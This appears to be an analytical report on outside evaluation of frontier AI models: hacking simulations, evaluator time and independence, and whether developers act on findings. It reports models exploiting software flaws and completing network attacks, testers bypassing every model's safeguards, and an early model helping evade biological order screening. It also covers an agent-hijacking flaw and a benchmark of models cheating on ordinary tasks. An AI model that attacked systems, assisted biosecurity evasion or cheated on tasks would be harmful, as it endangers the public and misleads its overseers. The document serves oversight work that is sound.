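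GPT-6.2 Astra had more successes than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's test, but the software flaws it uses became public before the newer model came out. GPT-6.2 Astra's training data may have included more discussion of those flaws, in which case some of the gain would come from memory. Irregular's work is better evidence of ability beyond memory because it included previously unknown flaws. GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited several of these in widely used systems. One let a malicious app read private data without permission on a popular mobile operating system.

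Irregular's results support part of the Critical rating by confirming that GPT-6 Astra can find and use unknown flaws by itself. The model's failure against fully protected targets is harder to reconcile with the rating, because the threshold concerns "hardened" systems. However, the model had already succeeded against two such systems in OpenAI's expert-led assessments.

Zero Energy does not fully test the other condition for Critical, a complete attack on a hardened target. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI admitting that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. A misconfigured router let them pose as machines inside the network. The results therefore show what the models could do after getting in, and AISI plans to test them from outside the network in the next version.

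The network also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, only automated protection. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because it didn't work well in the simulation. A result like this wouldn't settle whether a model meets Anthropic's Tier 2, which requires it to stay inside a network while defenders try to remove it.

But the test had other limits, which suggest that the models could do more than it showed. Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks a bigger budget, better tools or a person guiding the model could improve the results. According to Engadget, AISI regards the results as a minimum and had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network.

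### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier simulation called The Last Ones. The model completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later version did so in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to establish that the success rate doubled within a month. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would still occur more than a third of the time. It is clearer that the model could sometimes complete the whole attack, because three successes are much stronger evidence of that than of any particular success rate.

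Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. The Last Ones simulated a small, weakly defended network, whereas Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The contrast suggests rapid progress since April. But Mythos Preview's results come from The Last Ones, so they can't show how it would have done on Zero Energy, and they provide little evidence about Anthropic's later models.

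An institute that tests several companies' models can still offer a comparison that the companies' own scorecards don't. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of such testing, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives some of the results. Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between generations, from minutes to several hours, though they could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. A developer's scorecard could show the first trend for its own models, but readers would need an outside evaluator to know whether both trends held across the industry.

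### Time, control and money

Outside evaluators often have very little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra, 15 working days in all. It received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. But OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November, so SecureBio had only a week to test what OpenAI was about to release.

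A week may be enough time to test a model on written questions but far too short to test it on attacking a network. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours per attempt, so an evaluator running one at a time would finish about four in a week. If all four failed, the model's success rate could still be as high as 53%. The evaluator could run several attempts at once only if the developer allowed enough use of the model.

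Evaluators acknowledge these limits. When the US and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they called their findings preliminary and warned that more time and resources could have changed their conclusions. A developer that cites such a report as outside confirmation of a rating is claiming more than the evaluators did.

The developer may also influence what an evaluator tests and publishes. Brundage and colleagues write that companies usually grant non-public access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that companies can substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR did disclose that Anthropic could redact its findings. Review before publication can correct factual errors and keep dangerous details private, but it becomes a problem when the company can also remove a conclusion it dislikes, or when readers don't know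 whether it could.

Help from the developer raises a similar difficulty. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. Refusing that advice would have been a mistake, because the developer knows its model best. But if the developer withheld a better method, the evaluators might never notice.

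An evaluator that depends on developers for income has a reason not to upset them. A government institute is publicly funded, so it avoids that pressure, but it still depends on developers for access. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes its agreements with both governments' institutes as voluntary, so a company unhappy with a report could presumably stop cooperating. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose financial relationships and work under standard terms, with a waiting period before staff move between evaluators and developers. They also want auditors' pay to depend less on the company under review. Disclosure would be the easiest place to start, and most of the reports that Staufer and colleagues studied did not explain how the company had chosen or paid its evaluators.

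### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside findings. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse findings that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

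Companies had given no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

The study counted a company as having responded to a finding only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded, so the 86% figure doesn't mean that companies ignored 86% of the findings. Some findings may also have concerned models that companies were about to replace. The study therefore measures how well the public can verify that companies respond, and its results can't distinguish neglect from poor record-keeping.

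After the study period, SecureBio found a weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and then tested OpenAI's fix. SecureBio had asked the model for help evading the screening meant to stop dangerous biological orders. With the separate classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the early version lacked only a second layer of protection. Because SecureBio tested the update itself, the evidence that the change worked doesn't come only from OpenAI.

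OpenAI has also publicly credited the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT agent in 2025. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI presented the work as an example of evaluators and developers resolving vulnerabilities quickly.

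Both cases concern defects that a company can fix without giving up a product. A finding that a model is too capable is harder to act on, because the remedy may be to delay the release or restrict who can use it. OpenAI also chose which collaborations to describe, whereas the Belfer researchers went through hundreds of reports. The examples show that companies sometimes respond, but they can't disprove the study's overall findings.

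The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in fields such as food, medicine and transport, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. One of them, Stephen Casper, also worked on the proposals for access levels and assurance levels, so the three works overlap in outlook as well as subject. Developers could answer much of the criticism without new rules. A system card could list each serious outside finding, what the developer changed, and whether the evaluator tested the change.

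### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Evaluators who work inside a company for months would be less short of time. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged to match the commitment.

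Embedded evaluators could see results as they came in, including those from models the company used only internally. They could also check whether the company had abandoned an inconvenient test or changed its interpretation of a threshold halfway through. This would be especially useful for AI research, the area that public reports cover least. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions or hope to be hired there. The arrangement will be much less useful if evaluators need the company's permission to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

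Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, unlike the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

An external audit could range from reading a company's procedures to testing its models. An auditor that examines only internal controls could confirm that the right committee approved a rating without learning whether the rating was correct. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, the public could not have much confidence in the result unless the company gave the auditor substantial non-public information and the auditor tested the company's statements against it.

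### Gray Swan's public tracker

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, publishes results that readers can compare across developers. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold up or how AI agents behave, although the company describes its work as testing for harmful capabilities. The table below shows three of the benchmarks, and lower figures are better in every column.

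| Model | Chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards on chemical weapons | The same for biological weapons | Share of ordinary tasks on which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These figures can't confirm or refute a capability rating, because a model could score 0% on biological weapons either by refusing every request or by being unable to give useful help. The tracker is more informative about the safeguards that a rating requires, and about conduct that OpenAI's scorecard doesn't rate. A low rate offers less protection against a persistent attacker than it seems to. GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards failed on 2.9% of attempts, so if each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 45% chance of getting past them at least once, though the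 answer might still be wrong or useless.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models whose names they don't know. These have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024, far more than a small team could generate before a release. In the November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant.

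Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers evaluations they can cite in their model cards. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* reports that Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board. The company has also built a product that enforces safety rules on AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that models need protection.

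OpenAI's good results are not evidence of favouritism, and Gray Swan has an independence policy and promises to publish every result. However, Gray Swan writes the tests and keeps the questions private. This keeps the questions out of training data but makes the tests hard for anyone else to repeat. Another evaluator with no ties to Gray Swan or OpenAI could inspect the questions in confidence and rerun a sample of them on both OpenAI's and Google's models.
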